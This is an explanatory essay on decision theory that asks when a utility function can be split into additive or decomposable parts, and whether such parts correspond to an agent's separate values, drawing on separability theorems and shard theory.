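# Decomposable utility functions, multiple values and independent activation

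## What does it mean for an agent to have several values, and for a utility function to have parts?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Most agents want more than one thing. A person may care about food, company and health, and the usual way to describe such a person is to give the function one part for each concern and combine the parts into a total. In shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, a human value is instead an influence on decisions that is active in some circumstances and inactive in others. A fixed list of terms seems to leave out this variation, though whether it does depends on how one describes the outcomes and what one wants the function for.

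### Preference and utility

Suppose Mara is deciding how to spend an evening and cares about only two things, a good meal and the company of a friend, each of which she either gets or doesn't. Her evening can then go four ways: a good meal with the friend, a plain meal with the friend, a good meal alone, or a plain meal alone. Each is an outcome, a description of how things turn out that settles everything she cares about. "A good meal" is not an outcome, since it leaves open whether the friend is there.

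Suppose Mara prefers the four evenings in the order just given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes two competing readings of what this means. One, popular among economists, is that to prefer an option is just to be disposed to choose it. Most philosophers instead take a preference to be a judgement that one thing is more desirable than another, and they think this judgement explains the choice. Much of the argument about values depends on this difference.

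Any numbers in the right order represent Mara's ranking, so 10, 6, 4 and 0 work as well as 10, 9, 8 and 0. Decision theorists call such a function ordinal, meaning that it ranks sure outcomes and carries no other information.

Ordinal numbers fail as soon as chance comes in. Offer Mara a coin toss that gives her the best evening on heads and the worst on tails, with a good meal alone as the safe alternative. The standard way to evaluate such a lottery is by its expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added up:

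EU = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

With the first set of numbers, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is higher than the 4 for a good meal alone. With the second set, its expected utility is also 5, but a good meal alone has a utility of 8. The two sets lead to opposite choices even though they rank the sure evenings identically.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got round this by using lotteries. Suppose Mara can choose between a plain meal with her friend and a lottery that gives her the best evening with some probability and the worst evening otherwise. The probability is varied until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at 60 per cent, the meal gets 6 on a scale from 0 for the worst evening to 10 for the best. Numbers found this way rank lotteries as well as sure outcomes, and the distances between them are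 meaningful. The zero point and the size of the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the numbers can't be used to compare Mara with anyone else. A friend with exactly the same preferences might feel far more or far less strongly about all four evenings.

### Parts of a utility function

Mara's numbers 10, 6, 4 and 0 have a simple structure. Give a good meal 4 points and the friend's company 6, with nothing for a plain meal or for being alone, and the four totals follow by addition. Each of the two scores is a component: a part of the utility function that depends on one aspect of the outcome. A utility function is additive if its total is a sum of components with fixed weights. In the standard form given in *Factored Utility*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, every component runs from 0 at its worst to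 1 at its best, and the weights sum to 1. Mara's function then reads

u = 0.4 · meal + 0.6 · company.

Additive utility functions are appealing largely because they take fewer numbers to specify. In his lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz considers an agent who cares about ten separate yes-or-no matters. These combine in 1,024 ways, and without further structure we have to specify the utility of each combination separately. If the function is additive, twenty numbers are enough.

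The parts must not overlap, though. In Schwarz's example, a flat-hunter compares a small central flat at £800 a month with a larger suburban one at £600. The suburban flat wins by 0 to −2 when the two are scored on location, size and cost. If the flat-hunter adds "short commute" and "can get up later" to the list, the central flat wins by 0 to −2. The flats haven't changed, but location is now counted three times. Someone who listed Mara's values as "company", "conversation" and "not being alone" would make the same mistake. The number of terms in a formula is therefore a poor guide to how many things an agent cares about.

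Addition is also only one way to combine components. Here, a utility function counts as decomposable if any fixed rule computes it from separate components. Suppose a good meal scores 2 and a plain one 1, the friend's company scores 3 and solitude 1, and the rule is to multiply. The four evenings then get 6, 3, 2 and 1, in the same order as before. But a good meal now adds three points when the friend is there and only one when Mara eats alone. No sum of a meal term and a company term can produce those four numbers, because a sum requires, roughly, that each part contribute the same amount whatever the values of the other parts.

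An additive utility function adds across aspects of a single outcome. This is easy to confuse with the formula for expected utility, which adds across the possible outcomes of a lottery. Mara can maximise expected utility with utilities of 6, 3, 2 and 1, so handling risk in the standard way is no evidence that an agent's values add up.

### Utility, reward and value

In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility measures how much an agent wants an outcome, whatever the source of the desire, including bodily cravings, moral commitments, terror, love, or an image of the person one would like to be. It does not mean pleasure, though the word once did and many people still understand it that way. A mother who knowingly takes on hardship for her children may be doing what her utility function ranks highest.

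The two pictures disagree about values in the sense of motives, the things that move an agent. Mara's attachment to her friend is a value in this sense. The 6 points for company are a theorist's measure of how much that attachment contributes to her overall ranking, and the definition of a value doesn't settle whether every value has a stable number like this.

In the theory of learning, reward is a number that an agent receives after each step, and the training procedure uses it to change what the agent will do later. Utility, by contrast, ranks outcomes for the agent as it is now. An agent trained with reward does not necessarily come to care about reward, just as Mara does not necessarily visit her friend in order to stimulate her own brain.

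### Context and activation

According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre CHAI, Pope and Turner take human values to be "shards", which are influences on decision-making that past reinforcement has formed and that particular contexts activate. For example, when someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. Eventually, the friend's presence alone inclines the person to spend time with him again.

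"Context" has a broad meaning here, as it does in *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013) by Franz Dietrich and Christian List, two choice theorists who have no connection with shard theory. In their paper, a context includes the options on offer and may also include a cue, a default, the room temperature, background music, or a state of the agent such as being drunk. A value's activation is how strongly it influences the current choice. Hunger raises the activation of Mara's interest in food, and a message from her friend raises the activation of her interest in company. A value is context-gated if its activation depends on the context in this way.

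Independent activation also requires that each value can rise or fall with its own triggers while the others stay as they are. Mara's two interests must be able to be both active, both inactive, or active one without the other, in either direction. If hunger always made her forget her friend, her interest in company would still be context-gated, but not independent of her interest in food. The earlier paper *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) allows both possibilities. An agent may be able to attend to any combination of an option's properties, or attention to some may prevent attention to others, as when a person who is thinking about payment stops considering the good an action does.

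What someone wants can change without any change in which of their values are active. In an exercise from Schwarz's notes, you want an invitation to a party, stop wanting it when you hear that Bob will be there, and want it again when you hear about the free beer. Your basic desires may have stayed the same while only your beliefs about the party changed. To show that a value has switched on, one has to rule out that new information alone explains the change.

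### Two views of having several values

On one view, Mara's several values are the several terms in her utility function. The main argument is that she has only one evening to spend. She cannot choose one act on moral grounds and a different one on emotional grounds, so all her motives must somehow be combined into an overall ranking. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz stays neutral about how this happens. If psychologists find 23 distinct factors that inhibit and reinforce one another in an intricate network, he is content to model the whole network with a single utility function.

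This view can also explain much apparent inconsistency. Schwarz's example is Emily, who is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one more or less at random, and then turns down £1 to swap it for the blue. Her behaviour makes no sense if her utility depends only on which mug she has, but it does if her utility also depends on whether she has to give up something she owns. Similarly, if "a good meal while hungry" and "a good meal while full" count as different outcomes, one fixed utility function can describe what looked like a change in Mara's values. Absorbing the context into the outcomes in this way is the main defence available to anyone who thinks a utility function is enough.

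On the other view, a value is something that becomes active in some situations and not in others, and a description that omits this fails to capture what the value is. Defenders of this view can grant that absorbing the context gets the choices right, but they object that the result no longer describes the agent's values. Dietrich and List distinguish two things that this approach conflates: caring about different properties in different contexts, and caring about the context itself. A guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl cares about the context, because taking an apple is rude only when it is the last one. Someone who becomes diet-conscious in certain surroundings need not care about those surroundings at all. They change what she attends to, so a function that treats them as part of what she wants misdescribes her.

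The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023) go further and reject the assumption of a common currency. They propose that people can compare options only in terms of particular "covering values", which may reflect their current goals or states. If they are right, there may be no all-purpose scale for comparing Mara's four evenings.

The second view also has a weakness, which is that claims about which values are active are hard to check. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, finds the idea of shifting attention interesting but is not entirely convinced. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue. A theorist who thought you were choosing by the colour of the cup would predict the same preference. Anyone who explains choices by which values are active therefore needs a way to identify those values that doesn't rely on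 the choices themselves.

### Three questions about a utility function

People who argue over whether a utility function captures an agent's values often want different things from it. The least demanding requirement is that it reproduce the agent's choices by assigning the highest number to whatever the agent picks. A harder requirement is that it describe the mechanism, so that each separate component of the function corresponds to something separate in the agent. A third is that it predict what the agent will do in situations where nobody has yet observed it.

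The first two jobs correspond to an old disagreement about what utilities are. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a behaviouristic reading, on which utilities merely represent preferences, with a mentalistic one, on which they are psychologically real. He argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing agents, but thinks that normative decision theory needs the behaviouristic one. Prediction has received less attention. Dietrich and List object that standard choice theory offers little guidance about new contexts. They argue that models which fit past choices equally well can give different predictions in those contexts, so it matters to get the psychology right.

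Mara's case shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a neighbour has watched her for a month. Every evening her friend phoned, and Mara could have a good meal alone or a plain one at the friend's. She stayed in when she was hungry and went out when she had eaten a late lunch. One model always assigns 6 points to company, and assigns a good meal 8 points if she is hungry and 2 if she is not. A second model differs only in assigning company 6 points after a phone call and 1 point otherwise. Both models match every choice she made that month.

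Suppose that one evening Mara is not hungry and the phone does not ring. The first model predicts that she will go to her friend's, 6 against 2, and the second that she will stay in, 2 against 1. If she stays in, the first model's prediction is wrong, but its supporters can repair the model by including the phone call in the outcomes. The repaired function will reproduce her choices on every evening so far. Those choices still don't show why the call matters. It may activate her interest in company, or she may want company just as much every night but dislike turning up uninvited. Telling these explanations apart would take other evidence, such as what she says about the quiet evenings.

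## When can preferences be written as a sum of separate parts?

Both of the neighbour's models add a score for the meal to a score for company. This assumes that Mara's preferences can be written as a sum, which may not be true. In the 1960s, economists and measurement theorists worked out which preferences can be written this way. The conditions are stricter if the sum has to match her choices between lotteries as well as her ranking of sure outcomes.

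### Sure outcomes

An attribute is an aspect of an outcome that can take different levels, such as what Mara eats or how long she sees her friend. If her utility is a sum, a good meal adds the same amount whether or not her friend is there. So if she prefers a good meal to a plain one when she is with her friend, she must also prefer it when she is alone. Preferential independence is the general form of this condition. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the rest if the preference between any two outcomes that differ only within that group doesn't depend on the levels of the other attributes.

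Wine and food fail the condition. Take someone who prefers red wine to white with meat, and white to red with fish. If a wine score w and a food score f added up to this person's utility, we would have

w(red) + f(meat) > w(white) + f(meat), so w(red) > w(white)

w(white) + f(fish) > w(red) + f(fish), so w(white) > w(red).

Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives an example in which the attributes are tonight's dinner and tomorrow's. The diner wants steak tonight if there will be chicken tomorrow, and chicken tonight if there will be steak tomorrow. A sum of separate parts can't represent these preferences, because it would have to give steak tonight both a higher and a lower number than chicken tonight. Fishburn warns that it often seems natural to rank the levels of each attribute first and then ask how to combine the rankings. That procedure assumes that each attribute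 has a single ranking, and the diner has no single ranking for tonight's dinner.

With three or more attributes, we have to check groups of attributes as well as single ones. In *Separability*, a chapter of Schwarz's lecture notes, a flat-hunter prefers 50 m² in the centre to 40 m² at the beach if both cost £500, but has the opposite preference if both cost £400. This person may still always prefer more space, a lower rent and the beach, other things being equal. But their ranking of combinations of size and location changes with the rent, so their preferences can't be written as a sum. Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of each attribute's values doesn't depend on the other attributes, and strongly separable if the same is true for every group of attributes.

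The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that strong separability is what a sum requires. The paper is now easiest to find as Debreu (1983), *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*. Suppose that an agent can compare any two outcomes, that the preferences are transitive, that at least three attributes matter, and that attributes and preferences vary continuously. Then a function of the form

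u = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

represents the preferences if and only if they are strongly separable. One doesn't even have to test every group. According to Weirich (2015), in *Separability*, a related theorem extends separability from suitably overlapping groups to all the others. For food, company and health, it is enough to test food with company and company with health.

The theorem also leaves little freedom in choosing the components. Any other set of components that represents the same preferences comes from the first by

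vᵢ = a·uᵢ + bᵢ,

with one positive number a for all of them and a separate constant bᵢ for each. It therefore makes sense to say that the step from a plain meal to a good one adds twice as much as an hour of company. This is surprising, because no lotteries have come in. Many other functions still represent the same ranking, for example the square of the total if all totals are positive, but they are no longer sums. Schwarz sees here a possible reply to economists who hold that only the order of utilities means anything.

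Fishburn describes one way to build such a scale. We start with a small increase in company, say from none to ten minutes, and find the improvement to a plain meal that Mara would accept in its place. From the improved meal, we find the next improvement that is worth the same ten minutes to her, and so on. Each meal in the series is then one unit better than the last. This algebraic approach, which goes back to Duncan Luce and John Tukey, assumes that some change in one attribute can always make up for a change in another. Debreu's topological approach relies on continuity instead. Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, generalised Debreu's theorem and argued that the algebraic approach is preferable.

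The uniqueness depends on having many levels to compare. Mara's original four evenings, ranked without lotteries, fit a sum with any positive weights as long as company has more weight than the meal, so 0.6 and 0.4 fit as well as 0.9 and 0.1.

### Why two attributes need an extra condition

Debreu's theorem requires at least three attributes because preferential independence is too weak for two. Fishburn shows this with the function u = xy + xʸ, where x can be 1, 2 or 3 and y can be 1, 3 or 5:

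| | y = 1 | y = 3 | y = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| x = 2 | 4 | 14 | 42 |
| x = 3 | 6 | 36 | 258 |

More of either attribute is always better, so each is preferentially independent of the other. The agent is indifferent between (2, 1) and (1, 3), which both get 4, and between (1, 5) and (3, 1), which both get 6. If a sum a(x) + b(y) represented these preferences, it would satisfy

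a(2) + b(1) = a(1) + b(3)

a(1) + b(5) = a(3) + b(1).

Adding the two equations and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides gives a(2) + b(5) = a(3) + b(3). The agent would then have to be indifferent between (2, 5) and (3, 3), but the table gives them 42 and 36.

The missing condition is double cancellation. Suppose Mara can have a plain meal, a good meal or a feast, and can see her friend not at all, for an hour or for the whole evening. She likes a feast with an hour of company at least as much as a good meal with a whole evening of it. She also likes a good meal alone at least as much as a plain meal with an hour of company. If her utility is a sum of a meal component m and a company component c, then

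m(feast) + c(hour) ≥ m(good) + c(evening)

m(good) + c(none) ≥ m(plain) + c(hour).

Add the two inequalities. The terms m(good) and c(hour) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

m(feast) + c(none) ≥ m(plain) + c(evening).

So she must like eating a feast alone at least as much as eating a plain meal with a whole evening of company. Double cancellation requires the third preference to follow from the first two in this way for any levels of the two attributes. Preferential independence alone does not guarantee that preferences can be written as a sum, but it does when combined with double cancellation and continuity.

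A third attribute makes the extra condition unnecessary because it can be used to measure differences in another attribute, as Fishburn's proof does. Suppose Mara also cares about her health, and find the improvement in health that exactly makes up for having a good meal instead of a feast. A feast alone in ordinary health is then as good as a good meal alone in better health. By her second preference, that is at least as good as a plain meal with an hour of company in better health, since the level of health doesn't affect the comparison. Her first preference now implies that an hour of company in better health is at least as good as a whole evening in ordinary health, whatever she eats. So the plain meal with an hour of company in better health is at least as good as the plain meal with a whole evening in ordinary health. Together, these steps show that a feast alone is at least as good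 as a plain meal with a whole evening of company, both in ordinary health. This is the conclusion double cancellation requires, and each step used only strong separability.

When the attributes have only a few levels, there may be no improvement in health of exactly the right size, and the argument fails. For finite sets, Fishburn gives a more general test. Preferences fail it if some list of them, at least one strict, contains every level of every attribute equally often on the preferred side and on the other side, because adding up such a list would make a number greater than itself. He notes that checking lists up to some fixed length is not enough for all finite sets. *Notes on Separability of Preferences* (2026), a draft survey of these conditions, reports that independence suffices for up to four yes-or-no attributes and gives a counterexample with five, labelled A to E. The agent prefers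 having B, C and E to having A and D, prefers A and E to B and C, prefers C and D to B and E, and prefers B alone to C and E. Each letter appears equally often on both sides, so these preferences cannot be written as a sum, although they pass every test of independence.

These complications don't arise for Mara's four evenings, which differ in only two attributes with two levels each. Any ranking in which she always prefers the good meal and always prefers company can be written as a sum.

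### Lotteries

Suppose we use lotteries to measure how strongly Mara wants each evening. A plain meal alone, or "nothing" for short, gets 0. A good meal alone gets 4, a plain meal with her friend gets 5, and a good meal with her friend gets 12.

A sum reproduces her ranking of these evenings. Give the meal 4 and company 5, and the totals are 0, 4, 5 and 9, in the right order. But offer her a choice between two coin tosses. One gives her both on heads and nothing on tails, and the other gives her the meal on heads and company on tails. Their expected utilities are

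0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6

0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5.

She prefers the first toss, but the sum gives 4.5 for both, which would mean she doesn't mind which she gets. Changing the weights doesn't help, because each toss gives her an even chance of the good meal and an even chance of company, so any sum of a meal term and a company term has the same expected value in both.

This is Fishburn's test for an additive utility function over lotteries. An agent passes if it finds two lotteries equally good whenever they give the same chance to each level of each attribute. Fishburn proves that expected utility has an additive form exactly when the agent passes. If every combination of levels is a possible outcome, checking even-chance lotteries like Mara's two tosses is enough. The condition is also called additive independence.

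The test is stricter than the tests for sure outcomes because fewer changes to the utility numbers preserve preferences between lotteries. In an exercise from Schwarz's notes, someone cares only about wealth and height, and the utility of a combination is wealth times height. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and keeps the order of the sure outcomes. But if the product also represented this person's preferences between lotteries, the logarithms would misrepresent them, since only the zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary for lotteries. Similarly, replacing Mara's 12 with 9 preserves her ranking of the sure outcomes but misrepresents her attitude to the coin tosses.

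Her four numbers show how far she is from a sum:

u(both) + u(nothing) − u(meal) − u(company) = 12 + 0 − 4 − 5 = 3.

The result is positive because the good meal and the company are worth more together than apart. In Fishburn's example it is probably negative. One lottery offers an even chance of earning $5,000 in each of two years or $100,000 in each. The other offers an even chance of $5,000 followed by $100,000 or the same amounts in reverse. Each year's chances are the same in both lotteries, but Fishburn suspects that many people would prefer the second, which guarantees $100,000 in one of the years. He adds that additive independence may be more reasonable for attributes that differ in kind, though Mara's preferences violate it even though a meal and company differ in kind.

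In *Graphical models for preference and utility*, Bacchus and Grove (2013) assign utilities to four combinations of health and wealth: 5 for healthy and wealthy, 2 for healthy and poor, 1 for sick and wealthy, and 0 for sick and poor. An even chance of both or neither has an expected utility of 2.5, while a lottery that makes all four states equally likely has an expected utility of 2. An additive function would give the two lotteries the same expected utility, because each offers a half chance of health and a half chance of wealth. In *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks*, Shoham (2013) points out that changing the 5 to a 3 makes the function additive, with 2 for health and 1 for wealth. Both versions rank the four states in the same order when there is no uncertainty.

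### Multiplying components and letting them overlap

Preferences that fail Fishburn's test may still have a lot of structure. One weaker condition is utility independence, which holds when an agent's preferences between gambles on some attributes don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. Mara satisfies it because, although the good meal adds 4 when she is alone and 7 when her friend is there, in either case she prefers the lottery with the higher chance of a good meal. With only two levels of meal, the condition requires nothing more.

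When an attribute has more than two levels, utility independence requires more than preferential independence. In Weirich's example, someone prefers more apples to fewer however many bananas are in the basket, but extra apples add less utility when there are more bananas. The number of bananas may therefore affect which gambles on apples this person accepts.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who wrote the standard textbook on decisions with several objectives, derived a multiplicative rule from utility independence. In Bacchus and Grove's statement of it, if every group of attributes is utility independent of the rest, then the utility function is either a sum or a product plus a constant:

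u = f₁(x₁) · f₂(x₂) · … · fₙ(xₙ) + c.

Mara's numbers fit the product. If a plain meal scores 5 and a good one 8, and being alone scores 4 and being with the friend 7, then the products for nothing, the meal, company and both are 20, 32, 35 and 56. Subtracting 20 and dividing by 3 gives 0, 4, 5 and 12. This changes only the zero and the unit, so the function also ranks her lotteries correctly.

The rule is more often written with every component running from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best, and with total utility on the same scale:

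1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

Here kᵢ is the utility of having attribute i at its best and all the others at their worst, and K measures the interaction. For Mara, k₁ is 4/12, k₂ is 5/12 and K is 1.8. As a check, when both components are 1, the right-hand side is 1.6 × 1.75 = 2.8, which equals 1 + K. The attributes reinforce each other if K is positive and partly replace each other if it is negative. As K approaches zero, the rule becomes a plain sum. The rule therefore uses a single number to describe the interaction among all the attributes.

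If each attribute is utility independent of the rest but larger groups of attributes are not, the components can interact in every combination. Shoham notes that the number of constants then grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten attributes can require about a thousand constants.

A different way to weaken the sum is to let its components share attributes, which goes by the name of generalised additive independence. Suppose a diner cares about wine, food and health. The wine has to suit the food, and the food has to suit the diner's state of health, but wine and health have nothing to do with each other. The utility function can then have the form

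u = f(wine, food) + g(food, health).

Fishburn proves that this works exactly when two lotteries are equally good whenever they agree on the joint chances of wine and food and on the joint chances of food and health. It makes no difference how the chances of wine and health go together beyond that. He also gives a formula for building such a function out of the utilities of particular outcomes. For the diner, with w₀ and h₀ as any reference levels of wine and health, it reads

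u(wine, food, health) = u(wine, food, h₀) + u(w₀, food, health) − u(w₀, food, h₀).

The last term is needed because the first two both count the food. If each attribute has ten levels, the two tables contain 200 entries in total, compared with 1,000 for all the combinations.

Bacchus and Grove draw such structures as graphs. Each attribute is a point, and a line joins two attributes that interact directly. In the diner's graph, lines join food to wine and food to health. Every path from wine to health runs through food, so wine and health are additively independent once the food is fixed. Bacchus and Grove prove that every utility function has a graph that shows exactly which independencies of this kind hold. For some functions, though, the graph joins every attribute to every other, so the function can't be split into smaller parts.

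Preferences also determine overlapping components less fully than they determine the components of a plain sum. We can add any function of food to f and subtract it from g without changing any total. The diner's preferences therefore don't determine how much of a dish's appeal belongs in the component with wine and how much in the one with health, which is a reason not to read the components as separate values.

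### Separability as a norm

Some agents' preferences are separable and others' are not, but Weirich argues that rationality requires certain forms of separability. He doesn't base this on theorems like Debreu's, because they assume separable preferences and so can't show that anyone ought to have them. He also takes utility to be strength of desire, and preferences can be represented by a sum even if the strengths of the desires behind them aren't additive.

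Weirich's argument starts from basic desires, which are desires for things an agent wants for their own sake. Suppose someone has basic desires for health and wisdom, and satisfying the desire for health has greater weight. Weirich holds that it then has greater weight no matter which other basic desires are satisfied, because the reasons for one basic desire are independent of the reasons for another. He infers from this independence that the utilities are separable and, for basic desires, additive. He denies that this is circular, since reasons and utilities are different things.

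The norm applies to an ideal agent with unlimited powers of thought, and only to some ways of dividing up what the agent cares about. Weirich gives pairs of gloves as an example of a division that fails, because whether it is better to have a left glove or a right one depends on the other glove. Some goods affect each other's value without causing this problem. Years of training make tennis more enjoyable for a professional player, but a future that is better because it contains tennis also makes the whole life better. The future can remain separable from the past, which is why Weirich thinks a rational agent can ignore sunk costs.

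Mara's 12 seems to violate the norm, but a defender can reply that her basic desires have been misdescribed. Schwarz makes this argument in *Is value additive?*. He likes cycling and he likes music, but not both at once, because he then can't focus on either. So he also cares about being able to focus, and once that is included, the values may add up. By the same reasoning, Mara cares about a third thing, sharing a good meal with her friend, which is worth 3 points. The total for both is then 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and the sum also gives the right values for the coin tosses.

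Schwarz acknowledges that additivity in his sense excludes no preferences. He presents it as a constraint on how to think about value, and if all else fails, one can treat each complete outcome as a single bearer of value, which makes any utility function additive. A commenter on his post questioned one of the technical assumptions, that some change in one component can always match a given intermediate value. If the happiness of people who deserve it always matters more than the happiness of people who don't, there may be a gap between the two that no amount of happiness fills. Schwarz replied that this may not be a serious constraint, since it might be possible to fill in the missing cases.

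A proposal from 2026 looks for independence in the way the world works. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, begins with a headache pill. Its utility depends on whether one has a headache, because one believes that it relieves headaches. If it turned out to have no effect, its utility should stop depending on the headache. Vassend generalises this with a notion of conditional utility, the amount that x adds once y is already given:

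u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

The condition is that once we hold a variable's direct effects fixed, the utility it adds doesn't depend on any other variable, except possibly its own causes. In Vassend's medical example, an antibiotic can relieve symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction, as can a risk factor in the patient. The risk factor normally affects the utility of giving the drug, but it makes no further difference once we fix whether the symptoms improve and whether the reaction occurs. If doctors discover that the risk factor doesn't cause the reaction, the drug and the risk factor become independent even without fixing those outcomes. When the condition holds across a whole causal graph, utility is a generalised additive function with one term for each variable and its direct effects.

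Vassend derives the condition from three assumptions: a thing's more distant effects add nothing to its conditional utility once its direct effects are given; an intervention changes utilities only where it changes the causal structure; and an act's utility depends on other factors only through the act's effects. The causal graph must also include every shared effect of its variables. For example, someone who treats orange juice and a medicine as independent may later learn that together they cause a nasty side effect, which the graph would need to include.

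This gives a more definite answer than Schwarz's about where to look for the missing part. If a good meal and a friend's company are worth more together, they should have some effect in common, perhaps a long conversation over dinner, and someone could check whether they do. But like Schwarz's answer, the condition can always be defended against an apparent counterexample, since anyone who finds no common effect can suspect that the graph is incomplete. It also doesn't constrain an agent who rejects the three assumptions, for instance because she wants the combination itself and doesn't care about its effects.

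### Interaction within a single utility function

A utility function can fail to be additive in any of these ways and still be decomposable, because the rule that combines its components need not be a sum. Even the wine drinker's function is decomposable. If red wine scores 1 and white −1, and meat scores 1 and fish −1, then multiplying the two scores gives 1 for red with meat and white with fish, and −1 for the two mismatches. Keeney and Raiffa's conditions don't allow this product, because changing the food reverses the preference between the wines.

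Decomposability rules out very little. Weirich constructs a decomposable function for four pairs of items in which neither item is separable from the other. He gives each item a number and then lists the total for each pair of numbers. Any utility function over a set of attributes can be decomposed the same way, by giving every level of every attribute its own number and using a lookup table as the combining rule. Decomposability can fail only if the components leave out something that matters, for example by giving two white wines the same score when one goes much better with fish. Knowing that an agent's utility function has parts is therefore not very informative unless we also know what the parts are and how they combine.

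It also follows that interaction between goods is no evidence against a single utility function. Mara, with her utilities of 0, 4, 5 and 12, maximises expected utility in every choice described here, and the wine drinker ranks the four dinners consistently. Their preferences just can't be written as a sum with one term for each good. Circular preferences would be a difficulty for a single function over these outcomes. So would preferences that reverse between occasions while the outcomes, as described, stay the same, for example if Mara ranked the same four evenings differently before and after lunch.

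## Does a utility function with several parts show that the agent has several values?

Leo wants money and nothing else. He earns some of it as wages and receives the rest as gifts from his parents, so his utility is

u = wages + gifts.

This function passes every test for a sum, including the test with lotteries, because an extra pound in wages is worth the same to Leo whatever his parents send. But he doesn't have two values, and adding terms for interest on his savings or coins he finds in the street wouldn't give him any more.

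The lottery test can sometimes reveal such a case. Suppose each further pound matters less to Leo than the last, and his utility is the square root of wages plus gifts. Wages of 9 alone give him 3, gifts of 16 alone give him 4, and both together give him 5 rather than 7. Someone who wants food and company separately, and for whom more of each matters less the more of it they have, could have the utility √food + √company, which is a sum. So when utility is not a sum of two terms, one possible reason is that both terms serve a single value. This is only weak evidence of a single value, though, because two things that an agent wants separately can also partly replace each other.

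We can also split a utility function in ways that have nothing to do with what the agent wants. Take any quantity g, such as the number of pigeons on Leo's roof, and write

u = (wages + g) + (gifts − g).

The pigeon terms cancel, so the two parts together still match all his choices. Debreu's theorem rules this out only by requiring each part to depend on its own attribute, and it takes the list of attributes as given.

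The choice of attributes matters a great deal. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view often credited to Kant, on which happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. He gives it these numbers:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 in the first row and subtracts 2 in the second, so no sum of virtue and happiness fits. But if we replace happiness with getting what one deserves, a sum fits, with 4 for virtue and 2 for desert. Schwarz takes cases like this to show that desert was one of the values all along. That may be true of Kant, but it doesn't follow from the arithmetic, because someone could rank the four cases the same way out of affection for the virtuous and spite towards the vicious, without any general idea of desert.

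### Several values without a sum

Nadia thinks an evening is only as good as its worse half. If we score food and company at 1 or 2 each, her utility is the smaller of the two scores:

u = min(food, company).

When the food scores 1, she is indifferent between the two levels of company, so a sum would have to give both levels the same number. The sum would then imply that she is also indifferent when the food scores 2, but in that case she prefers the better company. No sum can therefore represent her preferences, although she cares about both food and company.

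The same formula can also describe someone with one value, so it doesn't show whether the agent has one value or two. For example, a person with a drawer of loose gloves who wants only warm hands counts usable pairs, and the number of pairs is the smaller of the number of left gloves and the number of right gloves.

Nadia's utilities can still be written as a sum. In the simplest version of her case, an evening with both good food and company is worth 1 and the other three evenings are worth 0. Brown, who takes the example from the philosopher Graham Oddie, shows that these utilities can't be written as a sum over any pair of independent yes-or-no factors. He also shows that a sum always exists if the parts can be any propositions at all, as long as we avoid counting anything twice. Applied to Nadia, his method gives a third of a point each to "she doesn't have food alone", "she doesn't have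 company alone" and "she has at least one of them", and minus two thirds to "she doesn't have both". An evening with both makes the first three true, so the total is 1. An evening with food alone makes the last three true, so the total is 0.

Brown finds it very implausible that these parts explain why the evening is good, because propositions like these contain the least information about what happened. He concludes that additivity in this sense doesn't constrain how anyone values complete outcomes. If he is right, we can't learn how many values Nadia has from the fact that such a sum exists.

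### What would make one split the real one?

Perhaps the parts are separate values when the agent has separate reasons for wanting them. Leo wants both his wages and his gifts for what he can buy with them. His sister Ida makes all the same choices, and a pound from her parents is worth as much to her as a pound from her employer, but she values the gifts as a sign of affection. If their parents set up a standing order and forget about it, Ida loses something she cared about, while Leo doesn't mind.

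Cases like this are why *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are not basic, but are constructed by people from reasons and values. It also argues that unless we know those reasons, we are unlikely to predict a person's preferences about new options in ways they would endorse.

It is hard to know where a chain of reasons should stop. If Mara wants food and company because she enjoys them, then perhaps she has only one value, enjoyment. Weirich stops the chain at basic desires, which are for whatever an agent wants for its own sake, but we usually have to ask the agent what that is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that some psychological theories deny that reasons typically cause actions. People may instead produce reasons afterwards as justifications.

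A separate history of learning seems a worse criterion. Leo may have learned to like gifts as a child and wages in his first job, but still want both only as money. Conversely, years of family dinners could teach someone to love food and company at the same time, and either attachment could later be active without the other. Shard theory emphasizes how values form because this is useful evidence about what will activate them, but it doesn't show how many values an agent has now.

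The third test is to remove one part and see what happens to the other. If an illness destroys Mara's appetite and she still visits her friend, her interest in company doesn't depend on her interest in food. Leo, by contrast, can't stop caring about money from wages while still caring about money from gifts. The test also distinguishes Nadia from the glove owner, which the formula they share can't do. If Nadia loses interest in food, she will presumably choose her evenings by the company. But it makes no sense for the glove owner to stop caring about having a glove on the right hand and still want pairs.

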